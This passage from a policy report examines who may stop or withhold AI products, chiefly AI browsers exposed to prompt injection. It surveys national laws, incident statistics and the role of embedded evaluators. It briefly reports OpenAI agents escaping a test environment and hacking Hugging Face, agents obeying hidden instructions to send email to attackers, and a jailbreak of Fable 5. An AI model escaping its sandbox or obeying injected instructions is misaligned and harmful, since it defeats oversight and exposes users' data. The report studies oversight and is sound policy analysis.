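Congress has considered more direct powers. Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but when Perez wrote in October, Congress had not enacted any general power to stop AI. Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" obscures the hard part, which is deciding who may use the switch, on what evidence, and who answers for a mistake. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would require security standards for agents. Nair reports that the bill is aimed at federal contractors and that the standards would be voluntary for other companies.

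In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, according to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part that would override some state laws.

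Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A court hearing would meet much of that description and would have forced officials to produce their evidence against Fable 5. But the draft's threshold is so high that even thousands of stolen inboxes would probably not reach it. The draft might provide a way to stop a model that could help attackers shut down a power grid, but it would not cover an insecure browser.

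Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain and Vietnam

Britain had no binding law specifically on AI as of July 2026. Its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act lets the government's product safety office stop sales of insecure connected devices or order a recall. The law covers physical products such as cameras and smart speakers, but not a browser downloaded onto a laptop. Its security rules cover basics such as default passwords and how long updates will continue, so a speaker with an AI agent could meet them all and still follow a stranger's hidden instructions.

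Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, gives the state a more direct power. After a serious incident, the developer must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment when they consider it necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez calls this the most complete division of responsibility for stopping AI among the national laws in the survey. But the power applies only after an incident, so a researcher's demonstration might not be enough to trigger it. It also covers only the system involved, not its competitors.

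### The powers compared

An authority that can act against only one company at a time can still open cases against several companies and hold them to the same standard. The CPSC did something similar when it wrote to the whole hoverboard industry. But the authority would need evidence about each product, and users might move to a browser it had not yet examined.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Can it reach a category? |
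|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities, or the AI Office for most systems whose maker built the model | A risk to health, safety or rights, plus a breach of the act | No, one system at a time |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | No, one provider's model at a time |
| A new ban in the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | A vote to change the law | Yes |
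| Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | National authorities | A significant cybersecurity risk | Sweeps can examine one, but orders normally cover one product |
| Consumer product recalls and bans | CPSC | A risk of physical injury or illness | Yes, by rule, but perhaps not for software |
| Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | FTC | Substantial harm that users can't avoid and benefits don't outweigh, or deception | Only by a slow trade rule |
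| Emergency directives | CISA | A substantial threat to federal systems | Yes, but only on federal civilian systems |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | Yes, by rule, but only to limit foreign access |
| British product security law | Product safety office | A breach of basic security rules | No, one physical product at a time |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | A serious incident | No, one system at a time |

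## Whose judgment would be believed?

No company, agency or expert has all it needs to be widely believed on whether to withhold an AI product. Makers have the best evidence, but they lose money if they withhold the product. Governments can force makers to act, but may keep their reasons secret. Outside researchers publish their reasons but cannot order a hold. A decision would be more credible if independent testers established the facts, a regulator ordered a short hold, and a court could review the order.

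### Who stops harmful AI now?

In his study of AI harm, Perez found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, leaving 241 in which something did.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
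| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents. In 340, somebody had a way to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

For AI agents, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The maker of a hosted browser agent can already switch it off, so for AI browsers the question is mainly who should have the authority to do that.

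The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. Perez wrote a set of rules for classifying them, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules separately to 1,400 incidents. The rules excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. For the remaining incidents, the models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled the disagreements with a procedure fixed in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answers in five.

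The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain. Perez has no agreement figure for it, and under the rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms counted as a legal gap. A reader who thinks the real obstacle is the lack of a reliable filter for such content would move many of the 506 cases into the technical group.

The database also covers only reported incidents, and a company that quietly holds back a dangerous product may leave nothing to report. The rules did not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was over. The 80% figure may therefore exaggerate how rarely companies and governments act. The study shows who acts, but it does not assess whether the 241 stops were justified, so it does not show whose judgment deserves to be believed.

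### What makes a decision believable?

When a decision-maker announces that an AI browser is too dangerous to use, the public and the browser's maker have more reason to accept this if the decision-maker meets six conditions.

- Access to the evidence: it can examine the product, its defences and any records of real attacks.
- Technical skill: it can tell a serious attack from a harmless one.
- No stake in the result: it gains nothing from either answer.
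- Power to act: the maker has to comply.
- Published reasons: outsiders can check the argument.
- A way to appeal: somebody else can correct a mistake.

The conditions can conflict. Access often depends on the maker's permission, so a tester that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Publishing a working attack also helps criminals. A tester can reduce that danger by publishing its method and results immediately but withholding the attack itself until the flaw is patched.

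Here is a rough rating of the main candidates.

| Candidate | Access | Skill | No stake | Power | Published reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Yes | Yes | No | Own product only | Partly | No |
| Rival or platform owner | Partly | Yes | No | Platform owners only | Partly | Seldom |
| Security agency | Partly | Yes | Partly | Sometimes | Seldom | Limited |
| Product regulator | Partly | Partly | Mostly | If the law covers the harm | Yes | Yes |
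| Court | Through the parties | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst or insurer | Little | Partly | Partly | Over clients only | Partly | No |
| Academic researcher | From outside | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluator | Within agreed limits | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

### Makers, rivals and platform owners

A maker is easiest to believe when it acts against its own interest. Microsoft lost the main feature of its new laptops when it held back Recall, so few people had reason to doubt that it took the problem seriously. Microsoft later decided that a new way of extracting Recall's data was "not a vulnerability". That decision spared it another delay, so outsiders had more reason to want a second opinion. A maker that withholds a model for being too capable is harder to judge, because the announcement also advertises the model.

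Rivals have the skill to find flaws and a motive to exaggerate them. Amazon, which reported the Fable 5 jailbreak, had mixed interests because it invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models. Neither interest shows that its report was wrong. A regulator can treat a rival's report as a reason to investigate and ask a tester with no stake in the outcome to reproduce the result.

Platform owners can act quickly, as browser makers did against insecure plugins, but they often compete with the products they control. Google runs the Chrome extension store, so it could remove Claude for Chrome over prompt injection and leave its own Gemini agent in place, even though both can read and type into pages.

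Websites could also refuse to let AI agents in. According to Perez, disputes over such blocks will start from older cases about automated data collection. In one, LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from collecting data from its pages. hiQ won a preliminary injunction against the block, which an appeals court upheld twice. But more than five years after the dispute began, a court enforced LinkedIn's contract terms and the parties agreed to a permanent injunction against hiQ. A bank that shut out AI browsers might wait as long for a final outcome.

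### Agencies and courts

Government security agencies know about attacks that companies may never see, but they are used to secrecy and may want to exploit a flaw against foreign targets before anyone fixes it. The US government never published its order against Fable 5, so even security experts could not check whether its evidence justified the shutdown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did better on prompt injection by publicly explaining why language models confuse data with instructions, which any programmer can test.

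In principle, a product regulator fits the conditions best, because it usually has to give reasons for its decisions and others can challenge them. But it may lack staff who understand AI agents, and it has its own biases. If it leaves a browser on sale and thieves then empty a thousand bank accounts, reporters will ask why it did nothing. They will probably never report on a man who cannot use a mouse and may lose an hour a day because the regulator withheld a browser that was safe enough. Officials who expect blame only for leaving an unsafe product on sale will tend to be too cautious.

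An agency can also be biased the other way, because it may be slow to admit that it was wrong to approve a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the 737 MAX, and it grounded the plane later than China and the European Union did. Regulators do sometimes consider lost benefits, as the Food and Drug Administration did when it first decided against banning powdered gloves. A regulator could correct for some of this bias by publishing an estimate of what users would lose with every order and checking the estimate afterwards.

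Judges have no product to sell and must explain their rulings. They depend on the two sides for technical evidence, but they can still tell when an order goes further than the evidence supports. The judge in the drilling case could see, without needing engineering expertise, that the order covered shallower wells than the government's report did. Courts are better at this kind of review than at making the first decision, which may have to come within hours.

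Courts also need a law to apply. Of the 41 court-ordered stops that Perez found, 28 relied on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and 13 on private claims, such as breach of contract. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

### Analysts, insurers and academics

Analysts such as Gartner can warn about a whole category without waiting for a law. Their clients would blame them for a theft through a browser they had recommended, but would seldom notice the time lost by avoiding a safe one. That gives analysts much the same bias as a cautious regulator. They also sell advice, so they have a reason to issue striking warnings that attract attention.

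Insurers have more reason to judge the risk of AI browsers accurately, because they pay too many claims if they underestimate it and lose customers to cheaper competitors if they overestimate it. In the 1890s, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, the company behind the hoverboard standard. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and few thefts through AI browsers have come to light. They might instead exclude all losses caused by AI from their policies, which would not help anyone choose between Atlas and Firefox. Most people also have no insurance that covers a stolen inbox.

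Academic researchers have produced some of the most useful evidence on AI browsers, and they publish their methods. They also have interests of their own, though milder ones. A paper is easier to publish if its tests break seven browsers than if they break none, and companies often fund the research, as Microsoft did with its gift for the University of Washington study. Anyone can repeat a published test, so readers don't have to rely entirely on the researchers' good faith. But academics can't require a browser maker to show them its records of real attacks or to respond to their findings.

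### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The immediate cause came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing only the finished model. Some dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and others depend on how well the company monitors it.

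In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, had started work. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

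OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their access is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

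A dispute over access soon followed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a four-month project covering training, testing and the use of models inside OpenAI. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right, but they know about the disagreement because Apollo had secured the right to publicly describe the limits of its work.

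### Who may redact the report?

An evaluator's access does little for the public if the company can remove whatever it dislikes from the report. The terms vary.

| Assessment | What the company may do to the report |
|---|---|
| METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Redact non-public information |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Request redactions, and keep out all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
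| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

A company's formal rights do not reliably indicate how much it will remove. Anthropic had a complete veto over the October review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it redacted nothing. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the reports of METR's embedded team. Yet in November it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic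 said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and they differed in part from Anthropic's, which is some evidence of its independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

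Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted copy of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

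### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and has close ties to Anthropic that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR says it is funded by donations and that it discloses any conflict of interest it cannot remove, though AI companies have also given it access to their models and free use of them.

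METR's most important weakness for withholding a product is that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors work for an agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot dismiss them over an unwelcome report. An embedded evaluator who found that a browser agent was leaking its users' email could tell the company and, subject to redaction, the public, but could not make the company switch the agent off.

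Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is further from an auditor's role. OpenAI says the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well help OpenAI make safer models, but it would be a poor choice to certify that a model is ready for release.

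Prompt injection is easier for outsiders to judge than most of the dangers these evaluators study. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that evidence should therefore be public, so that experts can't hide weak reasoning behind their authority. A prompt injection test has a clearer result, since the agent either sends the email to the attacker or doesn't. A laboratory can also subscribe to an AI browser and start attacking it the same day.

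Inside access would still help. An embedded tester could look for real thefts in the company's logs, see attacks the company had found but not published, and make sure nobody changed the model during a test.

### Dividing the work

Each candidate lacks something, so the best arrangement divides the decision among several bodies. One version would have five steps, though the time limits given are only examples.

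1. Anyone may report a flaw to the regulator, including a rival or the maker.
2. The regulator chooses a tester from an approved list and pays it from a levy on all makers. The tester has a week to try the attack on several products, and publishes its results and methods.
3. The regulator may order a hold of up to 30 days. It must state the release condition and explain why a narrower measure would not be enough.
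4. The maker can appeal immediately. The court does not test the product again, but checks whether the findings support the order.
5. The hold ends after 30 days unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons.

If makers chose and paid the testers, a laboratory that failed too many browsers would lose business to a more lenient one. The levy removes this incentive to be lenient, but a regulator eager to act might favour laboratories that tend to find problems. Assigning testers at random from the list would help prevent that.

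If criminals were already using an attack, a week would be too long to wait. The regulator could then order the hold before the tester reported, provided that the report came within the week and the hold lapsed if the tester could not reproduce the attack.

This procedure would have suited the dispute over whether the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed abilities that other models lacked. A tester with access to all the models could have tried the same technique on each and probably answered that question before Fable 5 returned. The procedure could not have settled the separate worry about foreign intelligence users, because that rested on secret evidence. A judge could have read the evidence in private, but the public would still have had to trust the judge's conclusion.

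Short holds work badly when nobody can fix the flaw. A regulator could renew a 30-day hold on AI browsers a dozen times, which would amount to a ban that no one had openly decided on. The law could limit the regulator to two renewals, after which the regulator would have to write a permanent rule with public comment or allow the products back on the market.

Existing systems divide the work differently.

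| Arrangement | Who establishes the facts | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car recalls | Usually the maker | The maker or the regulator | The maker may choose a weak remedy |
| American medical device approval | The maker, with the regulator checking | The regulator | Slow and expensive |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, within limits set by the company | The maker | The company can narrow the access |
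| Testers, regulator and court | Independent testers | The regulator, subject to appeal | Needs a new law and steady funding |

Perez proposes reforms that could strengthen any of these. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence, so a company could not narrow their access by reinterpreting an agreement. Authorities would also have emergency power over infrastructure, which could let them stop a dangerous agent through its cloud provider if the maker refused to act.

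### Should buyers decide?

The alternative is to leave AI browsers on sale and let each buyer choose. Buyers know their own needs better than a regulator. A law firm with confidential files may want to block browser agents completely, while a travel blogger with nothing sensitive in her accounts may lose very little in an attack. A mistake by one buyer affects fewer people than a mistake by a government, and the buyer can reverse it the next day. Different choices also produce evidence, because companies that allow the browsers can learn things that those blocking them cannot.

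Most buyers can't judge how secure the product is. Makers publish attack success rates from different tests, and victims may never notice a theft, so neither advertising nor a user's own experience is a reliable guide. Testing is also much cheaper per person for a large organisation. If a thorough test cost $50,000, a company with 20,000 employees would pay $2.50 per employee, a company with 20 employees would pay $2,500 per employee, and an individual would pay the full $50,000.

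Nor does the buyer suffer all the harm, since a stolen inbox also contains other people's messages.

Independent tests would remove some of these problems without taking the choice away. If a laboratory published comparable results for every AI browser, the small company could use them for free, and makers would have a reason to compete on security. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. Buyers would need repeatable tests to compare products.

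Published results would help employers more than private users. A company can have a specialist read a laboratory's report and set a policy for its staff, but most people will keep their browser's default settings. Buyers could reasonably decide for themselves whether to use an agent on public web pages. A regulator would have a stronger case for setting the default for an agent that reads strangers' text while logged in to email or a bank, since the people at risk include many who never chose the product.
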